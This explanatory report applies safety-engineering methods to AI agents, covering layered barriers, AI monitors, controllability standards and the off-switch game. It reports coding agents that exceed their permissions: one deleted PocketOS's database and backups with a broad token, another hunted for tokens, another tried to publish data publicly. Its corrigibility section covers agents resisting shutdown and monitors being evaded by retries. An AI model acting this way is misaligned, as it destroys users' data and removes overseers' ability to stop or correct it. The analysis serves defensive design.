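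### Aviation's methods, condition by condition

Aviation authorities can set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours partly because airliners meet conditions that let engineers infer the behaviour of the whole aircraft from its parts, and its future behaviour from its past behaviour. AI systems meet fewer of these conditions. How many a system meets depends heavily on whether it is a fixed learned component, such as the pedestrian detector in a car, or a general-purpose agent.

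| Condition | Fixed learned component | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | No: training examples stand in for rules | No: each user sets new tasks in ordinary language |
| Repeatable behaviour | Mostly | No |
| Known failure modes | Partly: engineers know the types but not what triggers them | No, unless the company limits its tools |
| Independent component failures | Only if the backup works in a different way | Seldom, if the backup is another language model |
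| Stable operating conditions | Partly: the maker can limit where people use it | No: websites, tools and requests keep changing |
| Slow design change | Yes, if the maker freezes it | Seldom: vendors often replace the model |

Engineers who write flight software start from a list of what the program must do and test the program against it. Nobody can write such a list for a pedestrian detector, because no set of rules about pixels covers everyone who might cross a road. An agent's job is even less defined, but a company can still specify a few things the agent must never do. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that pursues the user's goal but never deletes files outside its working folder. Ordinary software can enforce that rule even if nobody has specified the rest of the agent's behaviour.

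A full specification can also be wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software worked as its designers had specified when it pushed each aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Aviation's conditions therefore help engineers show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is right.

Repeatability determines how much a single test can prove. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires software to give the same output for the same input, and a detector that no longer learns comes close to this. Language models can give different outputs for the same input even with their randomness setting at zero. Servers process requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding in their calculations, and these small differences can lead the model to choose a different word or, in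 an agent, a different command. Testers therefore have to repeat each test and set a required pass rate. Repeatability does not prevent consistent faults, such as a detector missing people in wheelchairs every time.

Engineers also know roughly how a detector can fail. It may miss a person, report one who is not there or put a person in the wrong place. They can plan for each of these failures, but they do not know which scenes will trigger them. An agent that can use any website or program can fail in many more ways, because its tools allow many more kinds of mistake. Giving it fewer tools reduces the number of ways it can fail.

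Aircraft designers rely on backups, so it matters that the backups are independent. They can give an aircraft several hydraulic systems and route the pipes separately. A car maker can pair a camera with radar, which does not depend on light. A second language model is a weaker backup for the first, since both may make the same mistakes. When agents pass work to one another, one may also accept a fact that another invented. A permission rule in the database, like the furniture company's, is more independent than a second model.

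Aircraft makers know the range of temperatures, vibration and electrical interference that their equipment will meet, and test it across that range. The maker of a driverless car can limit its detector to mapped city streets, but roadworks and bad weather will still change what the cameras see. An agent's surroundings change when a website's layout or a supplier's data changes. The Princeton results are fairly encouraging on this point, because most agents handled new date formats and renamed fields well. The tests did not include bigger changes, such as a new database structure.

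The last condition may be the hardest for AI companies to accept. An airliner's design can stay in service for decades, so evidence about it builds up. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the newer model's accuracy on τ-bench was 19 percentage points higher. A customer that had spent those four months testing the first model could not assume that the results applied to the second. Fast change lets a vendor correct a known fault in days, but each correction also makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Rabanser and colleagues note that even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour.

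A carmaker can therefore borrow much from aviation for a detector that it freezes and uses in a limited area, but a company with a general-purpose agent can borrow far less unless it recreates some of the missing conditions. It might stay on one version of the model, give the agent a few tools with fixed permissions, and repeat its tests before accepting an update. Aviation's numerical methods would then apply mainly to the software around the agent, which engineers can specify and test like other software.

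### Why a reliable system can still be unsafe

Some safety engineers think this line of work measures the wrong thing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that AI researchers keep mistaking a model's reliability for safety. Following Leveson, Dobbe holds that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, because safety depends on how the people, software and rules in a system work together.

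Dobbe argues that reliability is not sufficient for safety, using the example of facial recognition. As these systems become more accurate, someone can use them to persecute a group of people more effectively. This danger is real, but it comes from deliberate misuse, so it does not show that a reliable system can cause an accident. The 737 MAX is a better example, because its software did its specified job and people died. Reliability can even make a system less safe, since a coding agent that always finishes its tasks will also finish the ones it should have abandoned.

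Dobbe's contrasting example is the use of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast may cost money, but aircraft can still fly safely because crews receive up-to-date measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues observe that many coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it working alone.

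The weather example convincingly shows that an airline can tolerate an unreliable forecast. But this is only because the measurements and the pilots are dependable, and the airline has to check that they are. This largely settles the disagreement between the Princeton group, which calls reliability a necessary condition for using an agent, and Dobbe, who says that safety does not require it. Dobbe is right that a component need not be reliable if something else catches its mistakes, but anyone who argues this needs evidence of how reliably those mistakes are caught.

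In the furniture company's fault tree, for example, the customers' records are permanently lost about once in 500 years. A perfect agent would halve the risk to the live data, so the records would be lost about once in 1,000 years. If the company kept the imperfect agent but reduced the share of unusable backups from one in 20 to one in 100, it would lose the records about once in 2,500 years, as long as the agent's login could not reach the backups. The improvement in the backups would also be far easier to verify. About 300 successful test restores in a row would support the new figure, while supporting even the agent's present failure rate would take 750,000 tasks without a failure.

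## Designing so that failures do little harm

When engineers cannot prove that a component will hardly ever fail, they can still design the system so that the component's failures do little harm. The furniture company, for example, can do this with better backups.

### The order of preference

Safety engineers prefer measures that keep working when people make mistakes or components fail. The US Department of Defense's 2012 standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, ranks five kinds of measure from most to least effective. Designers should first look for a design without the hazard. If there is none, they should alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. The third option is to add devices that interrupt an accident as it develops, the fourth is to add warnings, and the last is to use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The Department advises against relying on this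 last group alone when a hazard could kill or permanently disable someone.

| Preference | For a garage door | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the hazard | Fit a door with no motor | Give the agent no access to live data |
| 2. Make a loss less likely or less severe | Use a slower, weaker motor | Further training; narrower permissions; deletions that people can undo |
| 3. Contain it with a device | Add an electric eye that reverses the door | Filters and monitors that block an action |
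| 4. Warn people | Sound a buzzer while the door moves | Monitors that alert someone |
| 5. Rely on procedure | Tell children not to play with the opener | Human approval; usage rules; instructions to the model |

Some AI measures fit more than one row. A permission limit removes the hazard if the agent cannot delete any live data, but only makes a loss less likely if the agent can still delete some. Human approval stops the agent from acting without it, as a device would, but it belongs with the procedures because it works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

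Further training is harder to place. Like a design alteration, it changes the model itself, and it can make dangerous commands much rarer. But a trained model that still has the database login can still send a delete command. The Department of Defense reserves one probability level for hazards that designers have eliminated, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard to that level. That rule is about training people, but the reason for it applies equally to a model. If the furniture company relies on training, it has to show how rarely the agent will misuse the login, which would take 750,000 tasks without misuse. Taking the login away would only require checking that it no longer works.

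Instructions are weaker still, because they change only the text the model reads, and the model may misread it or give more weight to something else. Training and instructions matter most when an agent needs a dangerous capability for its work, such as moving money to issue refunds. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) therefore want better-aligned models as well as independent checks, monitoring, and controls on agents' access and tools.

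### A nine-second deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent apparently had rules against such a deletion, since a headline in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) quotes its output, "violated every principle I was given".

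PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token (a password for programs) on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent sent its delete command through an older route that deleted data immediately.

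The backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, so one command deleted both. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway, which also keeps off-site copies for disasters, later recovered all the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that a different coding agent had deleted a website's data and backups together the month before. Both cases match the worst branch of the furniture company's fault tree, in which the agent's login also gives access to the backups.

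### What each technique needs in order to work

*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access that the task requires. Somebody has to work out what the task requires, and the narrow option has to be easy to choose. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which token to pick. Least privilege also fails if the person or program can find a login with broader access. In an example in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent got a login error and began searching files for other tokens.

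Making an action reversible works only if the safeguard covers every way of taking that action. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the older route and to the deletion of backups. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time, and the loss has to be reversible. The furniture company can restore deleted addresses, but it cannot undo a leak after people have read the addresses.

A *rate limit* caps how much an agent can do in a given time, which gives people a chance to notice a problem. It has to count whatever the company is afraid of losing. A cap on the number of commands would not have helped PocketOS, where a single command did the damage. If the furniture company's database lets the agent delete 100 records an hour and someone checks every eight hours, the agent can delete at most 800 records before anyone looks. But a legitimate clean-up of 10,000 old records would take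 more than four days unless the engineer raised the limit.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing a loss. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway where two separately written programs controlled the signals. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, which is safe because stopped trains do not collide. The Airbus A310 also compared two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so when those programs disagreed, the system disconnected and the aircraft relied on backup procedures to keep flying and land. A designer has to know that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it in time.

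Sometimes engineers can't verify a complex controller that works better than a simple one. In a *Simplex architecture*, they let the complex controller run the system until the system nears a limit, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. The limit must be something a simple program can measure, and it must leave the simple controller enough room to act. Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second, the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and the simple controller takes half a second to react. The robot travels 1 metre before the brakes come on and another 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so the simple controller must take over at least 2 metres from a wall.

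Engineers can calculate how close a robot is to causing an accident because they know its physics, but nobody has a formula for how close a coding agent is to ruining a database. A simple program can still enforce a cruder limit, for example by undoing any change that deletes more than 100 records.

In a *staged release*, a vendor gives a new version to a few users first. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with auto mode, in which an AI monitor approves or blocks a coding agent's commands in place of the user. The company made auto mode the default for individuals and teams, but left it optional at first for large organisations. A staged release needs early users who resemble the later ones, and a way to withdraw the new version. It reveals common failures much faster than rare ones. If a vendor handles a million tasks a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a failure that occurs once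 in 1,000 tasks will happen about ten times on the first day. A failure that occurs once in 250,000 tasks will take 25 days to appear, on average.

### The current official list

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the current official list of such measures for AI agents in the US. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they note that it may also suit companies that use them. Its technical practices include the following:

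- Limit each agent's access to the information, systems and tools that its task needs.
- Use single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines set up for one task, and let agents communicate only through intended channels.
- Restrict network access, ideally to a list of approved addresses, and route the traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Find and restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running or copy a model's weights.
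- Give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any limits on it.

The last practice is an instruction, which the military standard ranks lowest. The other four limit what an agent can do. The agencies do not rank the five practices, but two of Anthropic's incidents show why a company should. The model that filed visa forms on a live State Department website could not have reached the site if its network access had been limited to the practice copy. Clearer instructions might have stopped it, but nobody could have been sure they would.

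An approved list would not have worked for the false homicide tip, because that test sent the model to randomly chosen web pages. A gateway that let the model read pages but blocked form submissions probably would have worked, though it would have made the test less realistic, since many ordinary web tasks involve filling in forms.

### The arithmetic of layers

Three independent barriers that each miss one bad command in 100 let through only one in a million, but a shared cause can undo most of that protection. Suppose that 10% of each barrier's misses have a cause that all three share, such as a command that looks like routine maintenance. Ten percent of one in 100 is one in 1,000, and those commands pass all three barriers together. The remaining misses add less than one in a million. In general, if n barriers each miss a share p of bad commands, and a fraction β of the misses have a shared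 cause, the share that gets through is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With β at 10%, adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would leave the chance that all the barriers fail at about one in 1,000. Reducing β to 5% would halve that chance. A company with several barriers therefore gains more from finding out what could defeat all of them than from adding another of the same kind.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment measured how often separately written programs fail together. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar echoes come from a missile, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main run of a million. Six programs never failed in the main run, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the programs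 had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson saw no fault in the specification that would explain the errors they examined. They warned that their result came from one small program and did not mean that engineers should never use several versions of a program.

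### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometry mistake. Using different programming languages helped little. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

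Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of the 387 failures came from one poor program that any two better ones could outvote. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

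The same problem affects AI models that check other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli took the right answer from a majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

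Two monitors whose errors had a correlation of 0.39 would be much less effective together than two whose errors were independent. If each missed one bad command in 100, both would miss about one in 250, instead of one in 10,000. The chance that both miss is p² + φp(1 − p), where p is each monitor's miss rate and φ is the correlation. The second monitor would catch only about 60% of what the first one missed. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that monitors' errors are as correlated as these judges' errors.

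Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

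People make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A person and an AI monitor should therefore complement each other, and in one respect they do, as their misses were nearly independent in a test by Anthropic. The company showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and ran its AI monitor on the same commands. The testers stopped 143 and the monitor stopped 937. Both missed 110, close to the 100 or so expected if their misses were independent.

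The testers still added almost nothing, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed. They also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 requests. They were not working on their own code, and people with more at stake might read more carefully. But the result shows that each barrier has to catch a good share of failures by itself, as well as fail for different reasons from the others.

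### What the furniture company should change

If the agent's login also gives access to the backups, the agent has the same 2% chance each year of destroying the records permanently as it has of destroying the live data. The engineer and the failing disk add another 0.1%, so the company should expect to lose the records about once in 48 years. The table below shows the effect and cost of each design change, assuming 30 commands per task, or 150,000 commands a year.

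| Design change | Benefit | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Put the backups under a login that the agent cannot reach | Permanent loss about once in 500 years instead of 48 | Almost none |
| Give the agent a separate, temporary login for live data | No access to live data in 4,950 of 5,000 tasks a year | The engineer issues a login about once a week |
| Fill the test copy with invented customers | No leak of real addresses from the test copy | Some faults appear only with real data |
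| Hold every deletion for 48 hours | No deleted records lost if someone notices in time | Extra storage; slower response when customers ask for erasure |
| Have an AI monitor check every command | Most dangerous commands blocked | About 600 false alarms a year |
| Have the engineer approve every command | Perhaps one dangerous command in seven stopped | 417 hours a year, at 10 seconds a command |

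Together, the first two changes would reduce the permanent loss to about once in 1,000 years if all tasks are equally risky, but the 50 that need live data are probably riskier than the rest. The 48-hour delay would not help if the agent overwrote every address with a wrong one, so the database should also keep the old values for a few days.

Approving every command takes the most time and achieves little. If the engineer approved only the commands in the 50 live tasks, they would spend about four hours a year on it and have fewer requests to tire of. The false alarm figures in the table come from Anthropic's tests on its own staff's work, in which the AI monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless commands. The agent can usually find another way after a false alarm, so most false alarms would cause only a short delay. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that its agent works nine times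 longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### Where the approach strains

Some AI systems have no obvious safe state. A chatbot can safely refuse to write a poem, but refusing to answer someone who has taken an overdose may do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving records can leave the database in a worse condition than if it had finished. Engineers can sometimes create a safe state, for example by having the database undo an incomplete move. This is much harder if the agent has already sent emails or placed orders.

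AI barriers have no fixed miss rate to put into the formula. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In the later study with paid testers, the monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which an earlier version let through 81% of risky actions. The requests in that test were often ambiguous, and some of the actions never reached the monitor because the agent is allowed to edit files inside its own project without a check.

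Designers can make an AI barrier more independent by limiting what it sees. Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade the monitor to approve something. Independence is easier to lose when people work from an AI system's output. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) maps the controls around highly autonomous agents, including a human code reviewer who acts on an AI reviewer's output. If the AI reviewer misses a flaw, the person may never look for it.

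The arithmetic is least reliable when an agent looks for gaps in its barriers. It treats each bad command as a single attempt, but an agent can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Anthropic's coding tool therefore hands control back to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. With a miss rate of 17%, three attempts would still give a 43% chance of at least one success, and the chance could be higher for an agent that learned from each refusal.

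An agent can behave this way without hostile aims. When one of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the monitor blocked it. The PocketOS agent used a route that lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay. To guard against such behaviour, engineers have to list every route to the dangerous action and put the barrier where the routes meet, which for stored data is usually the database. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise having both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls, but using AI systems only where they could not harm anything critical. At the furniture company, the engineer should change the password the agent has been using and search the servers for stored copies of any other login before giving the agent the new password.

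## Specifying what it means to control an AI system

A new password limits what the furniture company's agent can do, but the engineer may still need to stop it halfway through a task. *Controllability* is how far a person or another system can observe, redirect, take over or stop an AI system in time to prevent a loss. A requirement that the agent be "controllable" is too vague unless it specifies who must be able to do what, and how quickly. Control theorists, carmakers, standards bodies, EU lawmakers and AI alignment researchers define control differently, and an engineer would write a different requirement from each definition.

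### Reaching any state

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a system is controllable if its inputs can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what it does next. The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the standard test for controllability around 1960.

Take a warehouse robot on a straight track, whose state is its position and its speed. Once a second, a computer sends it a command that changes its speed:

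next position = position + speed

next speed = speed + command

Suppose the robot is standing at zero and should end up standing at 3 metres. A command of +3 sets it moving at 3 metres per second. Over the next second it travels 3 metres, and a command of −3 stops it there. Two well-chosen commands can produce any combination of position and speed.

Kalman's condition gives the answer without a search for the commands. Control theorists write the two equations as x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, u is the command, and A and B are tables of numbers. A system with n states is controllable exactly when the matrix

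[B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions. For the robot, A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1). Multiplying them gives AB = (1, 1). The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the robot is controllable.

Now suppose one command moves two robots by the same distance, and the state is their two positions. B and AB are then both (1, 1). The rank is only 1, because no command can change the distance between the robots.

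The companion property, *observability*, means that someone who knows the commands can work out the system's state from its outputs. If C describes what a sensor measures, the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ must also have rank n. A sensor that reads the first robot's position gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have rank 2, so two readings a second apart reveal the speed. A sensor that reads only the speed gives (0, 1) twice, so its readings can't reveal where the robot is.

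The rank test ignores the limits of real machines. The 3-metre move requires the robot to lose 3 metres per second of speed in one second, and brakes that can remove only 2 would let it overshoot. The test also requires equations, which nobody can write for a language model. Being able to reach every state is also the wrong aim for an agent, because the furniture company does not want any sequence of inputs to lead to an empty database. Its engineer needs to reach a few good states reliably and make some bad ones unreachable. But the distinction between steering and observing still applies, because a company that buys a stop button also needs a way to see what the agent is doing.

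### The share of drivers who can avoid harm

Carmakers use "controllability" to describe what people can do after something fails. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines it as how well the people involved can prevent a particular harm by reacting in time. These people can include the driver, passengers and anyone near the car. The US road safety regulator NHTSA gives this definition in a study of systems that keep a car centred in its lane. The standard has four classes of controllability.

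| Class | Description | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that the driver in question is a representative driver, so a professional test driver's skill is poor evidence. For class C2, an industry code of practice accepts a test in which 20 ordinary drivers all cope. By the rule for failure-free trials, this shows with 95% confidence only that at least 85% of drivers would cope. To show at least 90% with the same confidence, about 30 drivers would all have to cope.

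Engineers combine the class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises. This gives a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level. For a fault that could kill someone in a common situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D. How carefully the company has to build the electronics therefore depends on what it assumes about the driver. NHTSA's analysts gave the same fault, an unexpected loss of lane centring, level B if the driver was paying attention and level D if not. They doubted that drivers would always be attentive, and cited estimates that a distracted driver takes from 0.7 to about ten seconds to respond or look back at the road.

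The definition is hard to apply when there is no driver. NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard for such cars and put them all in C3. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the car's ability to rescue itself, called *transferability*. This is the probability that the car hands over to a fallback system and reaches a safe stop within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, roughly the time between a fault and the harm it would cause. Engineers would record how long the car takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and come to rest. They would also measure how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do, since they may have to avoid it.

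Shinde and colleagues distinguish the fallback engineers designed from the one the car can achieve in a particular place. A car built to pull over cannot do so if something blocks the shoulder. The furniture company has a similar problem if it plans to recover from the agent's mistakes by restoring a backup, since one backup in 20 is unusable.

### States, instructions and handovers

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, applies the idea to AI systems in general. It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, either an authorised person or another system, intervene in how the AI system works. To be controllable, the AI system has to show its state to the controller and to accept and carry out instructions that move it to another state.

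These conditions resemble observability and controllability in control theory, but the goal is more modest. Designers choose a limited set of target states that are acceptable to the system's stakeholders. Each state should be meaningful to the business, last long enough to be tested, be visible to qualified staff and be reachable through defined operations. ISO/IEC accept that designers of deep learning systems can never be sure they have listed every state, because they cannot predict every possible output.

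Under TS 8200, a state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose status is uncertain. This rule is strict for AI agents, because an engineer who can't tell what an agent is doing has to treat it as unsafe even if it is working perfectly. A system is *out of control* if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out a feasible instruction, for example because of a broken network connection.

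TS 8200 distinguishes safety from correct operation. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly blocks a loan because it overestimates the risk that the customer will not repay. This failure alone does not make the system's state unsafe. The customer might consider the blocked loan a harm, which is a good reason to settle the list of losses before classifying states as safe or unsafe.

In a *control transfer*, one controller releases a set of *control points*, such as switches or software functions, and another takes them over. Both the release and the takeover need to be specified. If an AI agent releases a database before an engineer takes over, a half-done change may never be finished. If the engineer takes over first, both may write to the same table. NHTSA's analysts identified the first problem in cars. Some lane-centring systems switch off when the driver stops paying attention,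 which can leave nobody steering.

Control also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define as the resources it uses, including time and energy, and its effects on the surroundings. The furniture company might lose some orders if it stopped the agent during the spring sale. TS 8200 recommends that transfers stay within "reasonable" limits of time, energy and complexity, so each company has to choose its own numbers.

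### People who can understand, override and stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system's maker must enable them to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is known as *automation bias*
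- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This list is broader than the engineering definitions because it includes what the person knows and how they are likely to behave, but it is less exact. The maker has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit for stopping the system and no share of people who must be able to stop it. Its clearest numerical requirement is for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

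Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives compliance dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. These dates are at least a year later than the original ones because the technical standards companies need to comply were late, according to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the new wording, which postpones the whole group of requirements that includes Article 14. A coding agent in a furniture shop would probably not count as high-risk even then, but its owner can still use the list.

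### A system that does not resist

The definitions so far mostly treat the system as doing what its controls make it do, but AI alignment researchers worry about a system that works against its controls. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason not to. For example, a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

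*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studies when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

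Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the good actions go ahead and the bad ones do not, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human judges wrongly at a rate e, some good actions stop and some bad ones go ahead, and waiting is worth

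0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth 5 if the human is wrong 10% of the time and 1 if the human is wrong half the time. It is better than acting at once only if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time.

That limit equals the probability that the action is bad, and the same holds for other probabilities. If the action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. With equal gains and losses, the robot has a reason to defer only to someone who is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 99% sure would bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance. A robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch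 it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use.

The robot may also be overconfident. Suppose it puts the chance that the action is good at 99% when the true figure is 50%, and the human is wrong 10% of the time. By its own estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 0 and waiting 4. People most need the off switch when the robot is wrong about what they want, but the same error may leave it with no reason to wait. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programming errors in how a robot represents human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

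Later results have mostly made the incentive look fragile:

- In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms can undergo repeated interruptions without learning to avoid them. Others need a modification first.
- In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.
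- In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet some mild-looking conditions will often try to press the shutdown button or prevent others from pressing it, even at a cost. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time.
- Also in 2024, Andrew Garber and colleagues gave the human and the robot different information. Even with a perfectly rational human, the best strategy for both can have the robot sometimes avoid shutdown, because it knows something the human does not.

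All of these results concern idealised agents, so only experiments can establish how often a coding agent built on a language model will resist a stop command. The results are still a reason for engineers to build a stop mechanism that works without the agent's cooperation.

The game also shows how little a careless reviewer adds. Anthropic's paid testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a reviewer did the same but approved every good action, waiting would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.86, or about 2.6, compared with 2 for acting without asking. The agent would still defer, as its designers hoped, but the human would gain only about 0.6 from it.

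### A time budget for the furniture company

The definitions lead to five different requirements for the furniture company's coding agent.

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control theory | The engineer can return the database to its state before any task, and can tell from its log what that state was |
| ISO 26262 | At least 90% of the people who might be on duty can stop a bad task before it causes a loss |
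| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | The agent is always idle, working on the test copy, working on live data or stopped; the engineer can see which, and can move it to "stopped" from any of the others |
| Article 14 | The engineer understands what the agent is doing, can reject or reverse its changes, and can halt it without leaving a change half done |
| Corrigibility | The agent never blocks, delays or works around a stop command, and never restarts itself after one |

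None of them gives a number of seconds. The car industry's method suggests how to find one, by adding up the time each step of a rescue takes and comparing the total with the time available.

Suppose the agent is updating customers' addresses in the live database at five actions a second and starts writing wrong ones. An alert reaches the engineer after 20 seconds. The engineer takes 90 seconds to read the log and decide what to do, and the stop command takes five seconds to work. The number of actions before the stop takes effect is

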